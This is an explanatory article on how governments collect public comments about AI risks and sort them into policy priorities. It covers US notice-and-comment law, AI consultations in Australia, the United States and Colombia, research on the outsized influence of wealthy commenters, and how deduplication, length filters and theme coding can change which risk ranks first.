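# How governments turn public testimony into priorities for AI risk

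## What does a government receive when it asks the public about AI risks?

Governments that plan to regulate or promote artificial intelligence (AI) often ask the public for its views first. A consultation is any formal request for these views, and each written reply is a comment, or submission. US agencies keep the replies and their own documents in an official file called a docket. Anyone may write in, so one docket can hold a parent's account of what a chatbot told her child, a 40-page technical paper, a trade association's brief against new rules and several thousand copies of a single letter. Officials have to draw a short list of priorities from this material, meaning decisions about which AI risks get attention, money or rules before others.

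In February 2025 the Trump administration asked the public for the "highest priority policy actions" to put in a national AI plan. The National Science Foundation's *Request for Information on the Development of an Artificial Intelligence Action Plan* (2025) listed risks as one of twenty possible topics, along with chips, energy and export controls, and limited each reply to 15 pages. The White House (2025) announced that it had published more than 10,000 replies. The exact number online is 10,068, after officials at NITRD, the federal computing research office that ran the consultation, removed duplicates and off-topic mail.

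*What Does America Think the Trump Administration Should Do About AI?* (2025) reports that individuals sent 9,313 of the comments, all of which the Washington think tank IFP used AI to read. About 95% of the individuals' comments concerned AI and copyright, often the effect on artists, and more than 90% were very short and, in IFP's judgment, without substance. IFP picked out 721 submissions from organizations as the most likely to contain real policy ideas. (IAPP, an association of privacy professionals, counted about 755.) IFP also extracted 4,784 recommendations, most often about standards and regulation, infrastructure (1,129), or data and intellectual property. About 605 dealt with gathering evidence about AI's risks.

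Counting the comments in the docket makes copyright the public's top priority by far, but counting the recommendations in the same docket produces a different list of priorities.

### Which comments must an agency answer?

One way US agencies consult the public is notice-and-comment rulemaking, which the Administrative Procedure Act of 1946 governs. The agency publishes a draft rule, takes comments, considers them and issues the final rule with a statement of its reasons. The Supreme Court said in *Perez v. Mortg. Bankers Ass'n* (2015) that the agency must also respond to significant comments.

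The Act requires agencies only to consider comments. In *The Duty to Respond to Rulemaking Comments*, the law professor Levin (2025) recounts that courts had for decades treated an unanswered objection as a sign that a rule was arbitrary. The Supreme Court then made answering objections a procedural duty, almost in passing, in a case about another issue. Levin thinks the duty is mostly good because it forces agencies to look at alternatives and gives the losing side an explanation. It also slows agencies down and can stop their rules from taking effect. In *Ohio v. EPA* (2024), the Court halted a federal air pollution plan because the agency had not properly answered one criticism. Four dissenting justices objected that only one comment in a very large file had raised the point, and had done so ambiguously.

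Courts usually treat a comment as "significant" if it is relevant and the agency would have to change the rule if it accepted the point. Agencies may ignore comments that are obscure, purely speculative or buried deep in a long document. The boundary is unclear, and Levin describes two appeals courts that disagreed about a New York land conservancy's warning about a tax rule for donated land rights. One held that the Treasury had improperly dismissed the warning, and the other held that it was too vague to need a reply. The test does not consider how many people commented, so an agency can be obliged to answer one person's good objection but not ten thousand comments that merely express dislike of the rule.

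Much of the priority-setting on AI happens outside this procedure. Agencies often use a request for information, a consultation held before any draft rule exists. The duty to respond almost certainly does not cover these requests, because it applies to comments on a proposed rule, made during that rule's comment period, and a request for information proposes no rule that a court could later strike down. This is an inference from the legal basis of the duty, not a court ruling, but agencies write their requests as if it were right. The National Science Foundation promised only to take comments "into consideration". When the National Telecommunications and Information Administration, a Commerce Department agency, asked about downloadable AI models in 2024, it promised to use the replies in a report to the president. A commenter who wants a reasoned reply has to raise the point again if an agency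 ever drafts a rule, or petition the agency to make one. Agencies must respond to petitions within a "reasonable time", but courts rarely enforce this requirement.

*Democratizing Rule Development* (Sant’Ambrogio and Staszewski, 2021), a study of how federal agencies involve the public, argues that officials make many of their most important choices, including which problems to take up, well before they publish a draft. Officials are also most open to persuasion at that stage. Comments on AI priorities therefore tend to arrive when they could have the most influence, but before officials are required to respond to them.

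### Evidence, argument and preference

The Act invites the public to submit "data, views, or arguments", and comments can be roughly sorted the same way. A comment can contain evidence about the world, a preference about what should happen, or an argument from premises to a conclusion. Most comments contain more than one of these.

Suppose a parent writes to the government with evidence of harm: a chatbot encouraged her daughter to skip meals. She then argues that chatbot companies should have to test their products before sale, as toymakers do. She closes with a preference, asking the government to put children's safety ahead of everything else. An official who labels the whole letter as only one of these will mishandle at least part of it.

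An official reading the evidence in public testimony needs to find out whether a reported harm happened and how often such harms happen. One accurate report can show that a harm occurs, but even many reports cannot show how common it is, because they come only from people who chose to write in. Ten parents who independently describe the same chatbot behavior give the official more reason for concern than one parent does, but ten copies of one parent's letter add no evidence about the chatbot. Brookings' *Robotic rulemaking* points out that personal stories can alert agencies to problems they had not anticipated, and reports from experience that agency staff work hard to check factual claims before relying on them.

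The argument needs a different test, which is whether a chatbot is enough like a toy for the comparison to hold. Who makes the comparison and how many people repeat it don't matter. If it is sound, officials need to receive it only once, and if they reject it, they can give a reason.

A parent who cares most about children is expressing a preference, which fact-checking can't prove right or wrong. It is useful to know how many people share her view, but a docket is a poor place to find out because commenters select themselves. Brookings warns against treating the number of commenters as a measure of public opinion. Measuring public opinion takes a survey of the population.

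US agencies mostly discount comments that only express a preference. The GW Regulatory Studies Center's *Summary* (2024) reports that participants in a roundtable at George Washington University considered comments that only support or oppose a proposal less useful than substantive ones, which supply data, economic information or first-hand knowledge, because an agency has to justify its rule from the factual record. The law generally neither requires nor allows agencies to weigh public opinion. Scholars of rulemaking agree that a comment period is not a vote, though Sant'Ambrogio and Staszewski note that one of them, Nina Mendelson, wants agencies to give the public's values more weight in some circumstances.

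Discarding comments that only state a preference makes sense when an agency is drafting a rule under a statute, because Congress has already chosen the goal. It makes less sense when a government is choosing priorities. Whether to deal with fake intimate images before lost jobs, for example, depends partly on how many people each harm reaches and how badly it hurts them. It also depends on how much a society minds one harm compared with the other, which no dataset will supply. Officials who discard every comment of this kind may lose information they need.

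### Three governments ask about AI

*Lost in Translation* (Aaronson and Moreno, 2025) compares who answered AI consultations in Australia, the United States and Colombia, and what the governments did with the answers. Aaronson and Moreno chose these countries partly because their governments publish the comments. Canada, for example, does not, on privacy grounds.

Australia made the most effort to consult the public. Its industry department published a discussion paper on safe and responsible AI in June 2023 and took submissions for two months. It also held a virtual town hall with 345 participants and eleven roundtables with about 200 more. During the consultation, a royal commission reported on Robodebt, an automated scheme that had unlawfully pursued welfare recipients for debts. Aaronson and Moreno suspect that the scandal encouraged people to make submissions. The department received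 510 submissions and put 447 of them online, according to the Australian Government's *Published responses* page.

In the United States, NTIA asked the public in February 2024 about "open-weight" models, whose trained parameters anyone can download and modify. It allowed about a month for responses and posed 9 questions with 52 sub-questions. Most commenters answered only a few, and some seemed confused. Aaronson and Moreno found little publicity beyond the official notice and speeches at Washington think tanks. They counted 326 comments, slightly fewer than NTIA's count of 332.

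Colombia's science ministry consulted the public on a draft roadmap for ethical and sustainable AI from January 29 to February 6, 2024. Seventy-three people took part, using a Google Form. The ministry had released the draft two days before the consultation opened but did not attach it to the announcement, and one respondent complained of trouble finding it.

| Type of respondent | Australia | United States | Colombia |
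|---|---|---|---|
| Individuals | 161 | 241 | 1 |
| Firms (Colombia: private sector) | 106 | 30 | 18 |
| Universities and think tanks (Colombia: academia) | 66 | 25 | 42 |
| Non-profits and civil society | 65 | 17 | 3 |
| Business associations | 30 | 9 | no separate count |
| Government bodies and staff | 5 | 0 | 8 |
| Other | 14 | 4 | 1 |
| Total | 447 published | 326 | 73 |

Individuals make up 74% of the American column, 36% of the Australian one and barely 1% of the Colombian one. The Colombian figure is misleadingly low because the form asked people which sector they worked in, so a lecturer who answered on her own behalf was counted under academia. The column still shows that experts and institutions dominated. Their replies may well have contained good evidence about AI, but we cannot infer from them what Colombians in general want.

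The Australian Government's *Safe and Responsible AI in Australia Consultation, Interim Response* (2024) reports that about 20% of submissions came from people writing in a personal capacity. Aaronson and Moreno found 161 individuals in the published submissions alone, which is 32% of all 510, so the confidential submissions cannot explain the gap. The government and Aaronson and Moreno must have distinguished private individuals from organizations differently. Their disagreement over such a simple classification is a reason to be wary of finer breakdowns.

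Aaronson and Moreno conclude that all three governments informed the public, consulted it and acknowledged its comments, but that none was "responsive", because none really changed its policy. This criticism best fits Colombia, whose ministry issued the final roadmap six days after the consultation closed, with the draft's structure and content intact and no changes marked. The ministry told the researchers by email that its technical team had analyzed the comments and incorporated relevant contributions, but this is hard to confirm from the roadmap.

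Aaronson and Moreno overreach in their criticism of the United States when they fault NTIA for not showing how the comments influenced its report. NTIA's *Dual-Use Foundation Models with Widely Available Model Weights* (2024) describes its findings as "based in large part" on the comments and the agency's meetings with outside groups, and its endnotes quote commenters by name. One note compares answers about how long open models take to catch up with closed ones. The Center for AI Policy estimated about a year and a half, the company Unlearn.AI estimated six months to a year, and Meta thought no general estimate was possible. NTIA sensibly presented these conflicting answers together and recommended that the government measure the lag. Aaronson and Moreno's criticism is stronger when applied to the commenters NTIA did not cite, who have no way to tell what became of their letters.

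Australia is the hardest case to judge. Its interim response reported that industry groups preferred to strengthen existing laws, while consumers and academics more often wanted new ones. The government promised to consider mandatory safeguards for high-risk uses and set up a temporary expert group, which Aaronson and Moreno trace to the feedback, but they do not call the government "responsive." According to *Australian Government Publishes Interim Response on AI*, a post by the AI auditing firm BABL AI, the country had turned toward voluntary standards by early 2026, which gives their judgment some support. The published record does not show whether officials stopped listening or changed their minds for other reasons.

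In the interim response, officials acknowledged that submissions differed over which risks were the most significant, urgent and probable. They sorted the risks into five groups (technical, opaque or unpredictable, domain-specific, systemic and unforeseen) but did not rank them, and ranking is the task that makes these dockets so difficult.

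## Whose comments change government decisions?

Well-resourced groups have the money, staff or lawyers to comment often, at length and in technical detail. If such groups sway officials more than other commenters do, any list of AI risks that officials draw from the comments will lean toward those groups' concerns. Researchers have looked for this advantage for about thirty years, mostly in US rulemaking, where they can compare the draft rule, the comments and the final rule. They still disagree. *Deliberative Rulemaking* (Wagner, West and colleagues, 2021) describes one camp that considers the comment period largely window-dressing and another that thinks comments do inform rules, even if participation is far from inclusive.

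Studies disagree partly because they measure different things. Suppose an agency drafts a mortgage rule that affects a large bank and a group of homebuyers. The homebuyers may never comment. If both sides do, the agency may discuss only the bank's comment when it explains the final rule. It may also discuss that comment for three pages and then refuse the bank's request. Who comments, whose comments the agency discusses and whose comments change the rule are separate questions, and the answer to one is weak evidence about the others.

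### Who takes part

*Inequality in Agency Rulemaking* (Carpenter, Dagonel and colleagues, 2024) is the first large study of wealth in rulemaking. It covers the Dodd-Frank Act, the 2010 law that tightened US financial regulation after the 2008 crisis. The researchers collected all 264,709 comments on the rules that seven agencies wrote under the act. They set aside comments from individuals, most of which were form letters, and looked up the remaining names in databases of nearly 500,000 banks, credit unions, listed companies and non-profits. They found 5,869 organizations, which had sent 52,672 comments. They measured the wealth of listed companies by stock market value and that of the other organizations mainly by assets.

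Organizations that commented were much richer than similar ones that did not. The average non-profit that commented had about $98 million in assets, compared with $9 million for those that did not. For credit unions, the averages were $675 million and $183 million. The relationship was weaker among listed companies, where the predicted chance of commenting rose only from about 7% for a company worth $1 billion to 14% for one worth $1 trillion.

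The profit motive also mattered. About 12% of commercial banks commented on at least one rule, compared with 2% of credit unions and 0.2% of non-profits outside banking. Carpenter and colleagues estimate that a commercial bank with $1 billion in assets had a 29% chance of commenting, while a non-profit savings association of the same size had a 12% chance. Money alone cannot explain that difference, so commercial banks presumably expected to gain more from commenting.

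People can also comment without addressing anything the agency is deciding. In *Who Gets Heeded?*, Fan and Yao (2026) split Environmental Protection Agency rules into separate obligations, such as a deadline or a reporting duty, and used a large language model to match comments to them. Commenters addressed only 684 of the 12,243 obligations in the draft rules, or 5.6%. Fan and Yao conclude that the main inequality is in who can find the clause that matters to them, understand it and contest it before the deadline.

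Fan and Yao's conclusion is plausible, but the evidence on who contests what is thin. Bulk downloads from the federal comment website leave out organizations' names, so they had to guess from each comment's title whether an organization or an individual had sent it. When they used a stricter method, too few organizations remained for a comparison.

### Whose comments agencies mention

An agency explains its final rule in a preamble, where it often cites comments by name, but a cited comment did not necessarily change the rule. In *Hearing, not heeding* (2026), a study of 854 federal rules from 2017 to 2023, Alexander Love found that about two thirds of the agencies' citations to comments came with no change to the binding text. Tran, Gueorguieva and colleagues (2026) recount in *Honest Brokers in AI Regulation* that Love also found agencies often cite comments they end up rejecting, particularly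 those from well-resourced groups.

Love argues that agencies acknowledge comments to build a record they can defend in court, while remaining free to decide as they like. They have good reason to build this record because they must respond to significant comments, and the commenters who can afford to sue are the riskiest to ignore. Holm and Goodwin (2025), in *Beyond Notice-and-Comment*, describe organized groups that send huge comments apparently aimed at "packing the record" for later litigation, while individuals tend to send mass comments with little new information.

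The difference between being mentioned and securing a change may also explain two seemingly conflicting findings about the Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC), which regulates US stock markets. Carpenter and colleagues note that Ban and You (2019) found the SEC more likely to name an organization in a preamble if the organization had spent more on lobbying, whereas Rashin (2020) found no link between an organization's resources and its success in securing policy changes.

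The SEC also cites academics, auditors and lawyers far more often than their effect on its final rules would predict, according to *Who Really Shapes SEC Rules?*, a CLS Blue Sky Blog post by Downing, Pündrich and Voelcker. They used an LLM to code more than 65,000 letters on 417 SEC proposals from 1995 to 2024. They suspect that the agency uses expert letters to frame its reasons even when it does not adopt the experts' positions.

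### Whose requests change the text

According to Tran and colleagues, early studies found little evidence that taking part gave business disproportionate influence. But Yackee and Yackee (2006), in *A Bias Towards Business?*, analyzed over 30 rules and almost 1,700 comments from 1994 to 2001 and concluded that business commenters had important influence on the content of final rules, while other commenters did not. Business influence also grew as businesses made up a larger share of the commenters.

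*Assessing Inter-Institutional Attention to and Influence on Government Regulations* (Yackee, 2006), a separate study of 40 rules, found that attention from Congress limited what interest groups could achieve. *Influence and the Administrative Process* (Haeder and Yackee, 2015) examined more than 1,500 agency rules reviewed by the White House budget office. Rules were more likely to change during the review when only business groups had lobbied the office, but not when only public interest groups had.

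These studies compared business with everyone else, so they don't show whether money makes the difference. Carpenter and colleagues tested this using measurements of each organization's wealth. They measured success by counting the words in each comment that belonged to phrases of ten or more words found in the final rule but not in the draft. Two documents rarely share ten words in a row by chance. By this measure, richer banks and companies had more success than poorer ones, but the pattern for non-profits was less clear.

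The highest-scoring comment came from the law firm White & Case, writing for the US Chamber of Commerce and others. It included a marked-up copy of the SEC's draft, and the SEC adopted several of the edits. But the activist group Occupy the SEC also scored in the top five. It had asked the SEC to extend limits on banks' investments to their top employees' investments, and the SEC did so.

To see what the richer companies were doing differently, Carpenter and colleagues then counted the legal citations in each comment and the technical terms that appear in a dictionary of finance and banking. Companies worth over $10 billion used around 1,000 technical terms in a comment, while smaller companies used about 100, according to The Regulatory Review's *When Money Talks, Agencies Listen*. Each extra legal citation was associated with about 14 more words shared with the final rule, and every ten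 extra technical terms with about one more word.

A mediation analysis, which estimates how much of a relationship a third factor explains, suggested that technical language explains much of the link between a listed company's value and the success of its comments. Legal citations explain a smaller share, and campaign donations and disclosed lobbying spending explain almost none. Non-profits with more volunteers did no better than those with fewer, so wealth does not seem to be a stand-in for popular support.

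These results are good evidence that agencies engage more with rich companies' comments, but weaker evidence that agencies do what those companies want. The count includes words in the preamble as well as in the rule itself, so an agency can raise a company's score by repeating its argument in order to reject it. Love's results suggest that this may happen often. Longer comments have more room for jargon and for phrases that might match, so length alone could produce some of the association. The count also doesn't measure importance, since 14 words could be a tidier definition or an exemption worth billions of dollars.

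In *When Will They Listen?*, a study for the free-market research group Mercatus Center, Shapiro avoided the word-matching problem by looking at what commenters asked for. He identified 708 issues that commenters had raised about 12 rules, each with an economic impact of at least $100 million. The agencies made changes on 42% of the issues.

| What the comment asked for or relied on | How often the agency agreed |
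|---|---|
| Clearer wording | 54% |
| A substantive change | 38% |
| An economic argument | 29% |
| A legal argument | 14% |

Shapiro's 42% doesn't contradict Love's two thirds, because Shapiro counted issues, including simple requests for clearer wording, while Love counted citations and looked for changes in binding text. In Shapiro's study, legal arguments drew the longest replies but the fewest concessions. This makes it more likely that some of the extra words Carpenter and colleagues found for each legal citation are discussion in the preamble.

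Shapiro found little sign that agencies favored industry. They refused 65% of requests for stricter rules and 59% of requests for looser ones, and it made no difference whether one commenter or several had raised an issue. *Policy Influence*, a study of public pressure campaigns, likewise reports little evidence that such campaigns increase lobbying success. But Shapiro classified requests, not the people who made them, so we can't tell from his figures whether rich groups got more of what they asked for.

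Even when an agency changes a provision that a comment addressed, the comment often doesn't explain the change. *DOCKET* (2026), a test of AI tools for rulemaking, used an LLM to examine 1,000 cases in which a comment concerned a provision that the agency had altered or added. The final text adopted the comment's wording in 13.8% of cases and met its concern in other words in 15.8%. The agency had rejected the suggestion in 35.4%, and in the remaining 35% the comment and the provision only shared a topic. Added provisions followed comments much more closely than altered ones did.

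### Does success prove influence?

If a company asks for a longer deadline and the final rule contains one, the agency may have decided on the extension before it read the company's comment.

Draft rules change a great deal whether or not anyone comments on a particular clause. In the EPA rules that Fan and Yao studied, agency staff revised 69% of the obligations that five or more commenters had addressed, but also 51.5% of the others. Leahey's *Only One-Third of Proposed Regulatory Obligations Survive to the Final Rule* gives an even higher rate of change in its title. Commenters will therefore often see changes to a clause they complained about, and some will take credit for them.

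Some rules attract both many comments and many revisions, so Fan and Yao compared obligations within the same rule. The gap shrank, and the remaining estimate was too imprecise to distinguish from zero. Whether commenters supported or opposed an obligation also made no clear difference. Agencies revised 68.3% of obligations with at least one supporter and 62.3% of those with at least one opponent, which is evidence against the idea that officials add up the comments for and against.

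Shapiro suggests that officials may also "over-propose", publishing a stricter draft than they want so that they can look responsive when they soften it. Du, Huang and colleagues (2026), in *Comments that Count*, looked for signs of this in share prices. They studied 25 SEC rules on corporate governance, meaning how shareholders oversee managers, and more than 6,600 letters about them. Over 96% of the letters from listed companies took the managers' side, compared with 8.4% of those from individuals. Companies' letters drew 69.4% more citations than academics' letters, and about one more favorable change for every three letters.

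When the SEC released its final rules, companies whose pro-management letters it cited in making a change the letters requested lost about 0.7% relative to the market over three days, while companies without such a success gained about 0.7%. Du and colleagues conclude that the changes were not staged, because share prices should not have moved if investors had expected the SEC to soften its drafts anyway. The result is evidence against a softening that investors expected, but it cannot exclude one that officials had planned in private, and it doesn't establish that the letters caused the changes.

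### Do richer groups send better evidence?

Rich groups may also succeed because their comments are more useful. In a survey that Tran and colleagues cite, 115 former EPA regulators said they valued comments with data and technical recommendations. An agency that listens to whoever supplies this information is doing what the law requires. The result is still unequal if only some groups can pay for the work, but the remedy would be to help the others produce evidence, not to have officials ignore good evidence from companies. Carpenter and colleagues suggest subsidies for legal and technical help.

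Research on environmental justice, the movement against unequal exposure to pollution, gives this idea some support. *The Environmental Justice Movement and Bureaucratic Policymaking* reports that, in a random sample of 182 rulemakings, local community groups and tribal governments were among the organizations least likely to get what they asked for. Substantive changes were more likely when public interest law organizations raised environmental justice concerns. Professional help may explain the difference, though these lawyers may also choose cases they expect to win.

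Carpenter and colleagues' measure of sophistication can't show whether the evidence was better, because it counts jargon and citations, and a comment can be full of both and still be wrong. Du and colleagues found that companies kept their advantage over academics even after controlling for the length and sophistication of letters. They suspect that the SEC gives companies more weight partly because companies can sue it. This conflicts with the view that expertise explains most of the advantage, but Carpenter and colleagues compared richer companies with poorer ones, while Du and colleagues compared companies with academics. Expertise might explain why richer companies have an advantage over poorer ones, while the threat of a lawsuit might explain why companies have an advantage over academics.

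The share price results also suggest that listed companies were not giving the SEC information that made its rules better for shareholders. If they had been, their shares should have risen when they won, but the shares fell. This fits Du and colleagues' view that managers were protecting themselves. Rules on corporate governance are unusual, however, because they set managers against their own shareholders. In a dispute over pollution or chatbots, managers and shareholders may well want the same thing, and a fall in the share price would not be a sign that the company had given bad evidence.

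### Influence before the draft

Comments on a draft cannot show what happened before the agency wrote it. In Downing and colleagues' data, companies' positions matched the SEC's draft text 64% of the time, compared with 39% for small investors. Among answers to the same question, companies' were 7.9 percentage points more likely than the average commenter's to agree with the draft. By the time the SEC adopted a provision, their advantage was only 1.2 points. Small investors did best with provisions that the SEC dropped, so they may have more power to stop a proposal than to shape one.

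Companies' small advantage at adoption could understate their influence, because it reflects only changes between the draft and final rule. Companies may have helped to shape the draft, and they have less reason to ask for changes to one they already like. Those that met SEC officials were about 7.2 points more likely to agree with the draft. A meeting accompanied 15% of companies' responses and about 1% of small investors'. However, the SEC may have agreed with those companies all along, and Downing and colleagues note that they measured agreement, not cause.

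Much of this early contact leaves little public trace. Libgober and Carpenter's *Lawyers as Lobbyists* describes Rodgin Cohen, a Wall Street lawyer whose name appears 19 times in the Federal Reserve's logs of staff meetings from 2010 to 2012. Cohen was not a registered lobbyist in those years, and probably did not have to be, because US disclosure law exempts comment letters and many other dealings with agencies. Libgober and Carpenter estimate that unregistered advocates working on Dodd-Frank may have outnumbered registered ones by more than three to two.

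Their work weakens one conclusion of the larger Dodd-Frank study, which Carpenter also co-wrote. That study found that lobbying expenditure explained almost none of rich companies' success, but it could count only disclosed spending. In one of its own examples, large banks had more access to officials than small ones did. While writing its rule on debit card fees, the Federal Reserve met individually with several large banks and no small ones, then turned down the small banks' request for a separate fee schedule.

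Studies of dockets can therefore credit comments with changes that agencies would have made anyway, and can miss advantages that companies secured before anyone could comment.

### How much of this applies to AI?

Libgober and Carpenter say that finance is not representative of all policy areas, and that they chose it partly for that reason. The sums are very large, and the companies have long experience with their regulators. The environmental studies cover a field with established rules, where a commenter can dispute a specific limit or reporting duty. A government deciding which AI risks to tackle first usually has no draft, so researchers have no earlier text to compare with the outcome.

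The finding about participation probably carries over best, since writing any long technical comment takes paid time. But a request for information is easier to answer than a 200-page draft, and individuals sent most of the comments in NTIA's consultation on open-weight models. The difference between mentioning a comment and changing a decision because of it should carry over too, because an agency can quote a comment in a report like NTIA's without following its advice.

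Whether companies will have the same influence over AI priorities depends on its source. If their influence comes mostly from the threat of a lawsuit, it should be weaker here, because a list of priorities contains little that a court could strike down. If it comes from technical knowledge, it could be stronger, because AI companies know things about their systems that officials cannot easily find out. Early access would matter a great deal in either case, because governments choose priorities at the stage when Sant'Ambrogio and Staszewski found officials most open to persuasion.

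Tran and colleagues examined 2,664 comments from 40 federal dockets related to AI and extracted the sources that each comment cited. Among comments of equal length, those from businesses contained less evidence overall, while those from universities, government bodies and civil society groups cited significantly more research and legal sources. If AI companies turn out to get more of what they ask for, citing more research is unlikely to be the reason.

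Counting citations can miss useful comments, since a company that describes its own unpublished safety tests may cite nothing and still tell officials something they could learn nowhere else. Tran and colleagues also left out more than 10,000 short comments, about 80% of them from individuals, and they measured what commenters supplied but not how agencies used it. A government could make its decisions easier to study by publishing a provisional ranking of AI risks before it asks for comments, along with a list of the outside groups its officials had already met. Researchers could then compare the provisional ranking with the final one.

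## How can the method of sorting comments favour well-resourced groups?

Officials can't weigh 10,000 comments one by one, so they first group the copies, set some comments aside, label the rest by subject and write up the result. Any of these steps can change which risk ranks highest, even though they look clerical.

Suppose a government asks which AI risks it should tackle first and receives 10,000 comments. Copies of one letter about chatbots and children make up 8,000 of them. Another 1,500 are personal accounts, 900 about losing work to AI and 600 about chatbots harming children. Companies send 450 briefs on the cost of complying with new rules, and experts send 50 papers on AI-assisted cyberattacks. The letters and personal accounts are all less than two pages long, and the briefs and papers are all longer.

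| Method (invented docket) | Comments left | Children | Lost jobs | Compliance costs | Cyberattacks |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Count every comment | 10,000 | 86% | 9% | 4.5% | 0.5% |
| Count the campaign letter once | 2,001 | 30% | 45% | 22.5% | 2.5% |
| Drop comments under two pages | 500 | 0% | 0% | 90% | 10% |

Three different subjects come first, even though the comments are the same in every row. The top subject in the last row is the cost of addressing an AI risk, rather than a risk itself. Cyberattacks never come first, however dangerous they may be, because only 50 people wrote about them.

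The invented campaign is large but not unrealistic. GW Regulatory Studies Center's *Are Agencies Responsive to Mass Comment Campaigns?* reports an average of 10,487 submissions per campaign to the EPA, but a median of only 408.

### Grouping the copies

Deduplication is usually the first step. The Environmental Data and Governance Initiative's *Research recommendations for writing informed public comments* warns that reviewers receive a form letter as a single comment, however many people send it. In the invented docket, this cuts the children's share from 86% to 30%, and the organization behind the letter loses most of its apparent support. Deduplication can therefore restrain a well-resourced group, since Holm and Goodwin found that major national non-profits had organized many of the form letters they studied.

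Companies lose less when duplicates are removed because they can pay someone to write each brief afresh. Software that looks for duplicates compares wording, so 450 briefs that make the same complaint in different words still count as 450 comments. Campaigns may soon avoid detection in the same way. GW Regulatory Studies Center's *The Role of Technology in Public Participation in the Regulatory Process* (2024) notes that generative AI lets one person produce many distinct comments with little effort, and that agencies' tools may miss comments that are similar but not identical.

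Holm and Goodwin noticed that smaller, often local organizations rely more on joint comments, which they use to show how many allies they have. This can put them at a disadvantage, because a joint letter from 60 community groups arrives as one document, while 60 companies that write separately send 60.

Deduplication can also hide evidence. Holm and Goodwin reproduce a comment on a federal rule about highway emissions that opens with the writer's account of commuting by bicycle for more than 40 years in five metropolitan areas, and of trouble with drivers since the pandemic. The rest is a campaign letter. An official who reads one sample letter from the group probably won't see that opening. *DOCKET* used a similar method to make 42.3 million comments manageable, grouping those with similar wording and extracting claims only from representative ones. This is reasonable for a study of broad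 patterns, but an agency looking for harms it doesn't know about may need the paragraph that someone added. Software could remove the shared text and show officials what is left.

Letters that are grouped together can still influence a decision. In 2022 CMS, the agency that runs Medicare, drafted a coverage policy for an Alzheimer's treatment that excluded people with Down syndrome. *A review of public comments* counts more than 1,000 comments, over 10% of the total, from people who identified themselves as relatives or caregivers of someone with Down syndrome, and credits their campaign with getting the exclusion removed. The review treats this case as an exception, because earlier research on the EPA found that campaigns there generally had no such effect. CMS did not separate duplicates from unique comments in its decision memo, so we can't tell whether the number of letters or the argument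 in them persuaded officials.

### Setting short comments aside

A minimum length favours people who have the time to write a long comment or the money to pay someone else to write one. In the invented docket, it removes all 1,500 personal accounts, which are the only comments that report first-hand experience. A parent may need only half a page to describe what a chatbot told her child.

It is not clear that any agency applies a formal length cutoff. US agencies must consider the relevant comments on a draft rule, including short ones, so a cutoff would be legally risky there. Researchers do use cutoffs. Tran and colleagues dropped 10,452 of 13,698 comments on AI as too short. An official with a deadline might get a similar result by reading the longest comments first and running out of time, but this is a guess that nobody seems to have tested.

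How much a minimum length favours well-resourced groups depends heavily on the threshold. Fan and Yao ignored comments of fewer than 50 characters, which removes statements like "I support this rule" and little else. A maximum length has the opposite effect. The National Science Foundation's 15-page limit for the AI Action Plan did not constrain individuals but forced trade associations to choose their best points.

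Some crude filters work against organizations. Of the 786,197 EPA comments in Fan and Yao's collection, 56.8% consisted only of an attachment. Organizations often submit PDFs, so a tool that read only the text box on the comment website would miss many of their submissions while keeping the short notes that individuals type.

### Deciding what is substantive

Officials then look for substantive comments. Personal accounts can qualify because first-hand knowledge counts. If officials accept all 1,500 accounts in the hypothetical docket and discard only the campaign letter, job loss still ranks first, with 45%.

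Suppose instead that the officials accept an account only if the writer attaches a record, such as a chat log or a dismissal letter, and that a third of the writers do. This leaves 300 accounts of lost jobs, 200 of harm to children, 450 company briefs and 50 expert papers. Compliance costs now come first, with 45% of the submissions, even though the officials have shown no preference for companies and have only decided how much proof to ask for.

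Officials' statements about comments suggest that many would want a good deal of supporting evidence. *Science Use in Regulatory Impact Analysis* (2015) quotes one regulator who said that staff consider every comment, but that a position without data behind it is "just not that useful". Another regulator saw some value in controversy as a chance to "test the waters" and learn what people think. EPA tells the public that a comment with information to support its argument is more likely to inform a decision than one that only agrees or disagrees. The survey of 115 former EPA regulators that Tran and colleagues cite also suggests a preference for supported comments. These sources don't show how the officials would classify a parent's letter with no chat log attached.

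Producing the preferred kind of comment costs money. Rossi and Stack (2023) point out in *Representative Rulemaking* that the detailed information agencies find most useful often comes from studies commissioned for the purpose. The Environmental Protection Network, a group of more than 550 former EPA staff and appointees, complains in *EPN Comments on Implementation of Section 2e of Executive Order* (2023) that the burden has fallen largely on commenters, which "benefits well-established players". Academics can gain too, because they produce data. *How can academic researchers more effectively contribute to environmental toxicology* advises scientists to send agencies information on hazards or exposure that a draft rule has missed.

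Holm and Goodwin tried to measure the difference in what people send. Their first study, the Center for Progressive Reform's *Bridging the Participation Gap*, covered 52,715 comments on five Biden administration climate and energy rules, which dealt with power line planning, gas project reviews, furnaces, clothes washers and highway emissions. The center, a progressive research and advocacy group, described a "two-tiered" system, with experienced organizations in one tier and individuals in the other. Most individuals commented anonymously, and the overwhelming majority took part through mass campaigns.

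In a later article, the pair analyzed a larger set of 88,925 comments on the same five rules, using a dictionary of technical keywords. Some organizations covered many topics, while others covered one in depth. Most comments from individuals were based on fewer than ten templates, nearly all about climate change. Comments rarely described personal experience, and those that did came from individuals.

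Holm and Goodwin explain why this matters using categories from the political scientists Bruce Williams and Albert Matheny. "Managerial" arguments rest on technical expertise, and "pluralist" ones on balancing competing interests. "Communitarian" arguments draw on a community's history and experience, often through stories. When companies or activists challenge a rule, judges generally fault an agency only for ignoring managerial or pluralist arguments. Agencies therefore have little reason to seek out stories, and campaigns push individuals to imitate technical language superficially.

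This is a plausible account of the incentives, and the study supports the part about who writes which kind of comment. But Holm and Goodwin built their dictionary to detect technical language, and it could easily miss some stories because they have no standard vocabulary. They acknowledge that the five rules were not a representative sample, and they did not measure what agencies did with the comments. *DOCKET* covers far more rules and is slightly more hopeful, finding technical content in about 30% of all comments and nearly one in ten from individuals. A test that looked only for technical content would still reject about nine in ten comments from individuals.

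### Coding comments into themes

When officials label the remaining comments by theme, their choice of labels can determine which theme ranks first. In the invented docket, 2,001 comments remain after officials group the copies. If they split the 900 accounts of lost work evenly among artists, clerks and drivers, each theme gets 300 comments, and children's safety moves into first place with 601. If they combine lost jobs with compliance costs under "economic effects", that theme accounts for 67% of the comments. A minister reading the summary could easily think that workers and companies had asked for the same thing.

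Holm and Goodwin give a similar example from energy policy. The Natural Resources Defense Council, an environmental group, might defend a renewable energy rule by citing its "socioeconomic impacts", such as better health and new industries. The American Gas Association might also cite socioeconomic impacts to attack the rule, because higher energy prices hurt poor households most. Counting comments by theme would add these opposing comments together.

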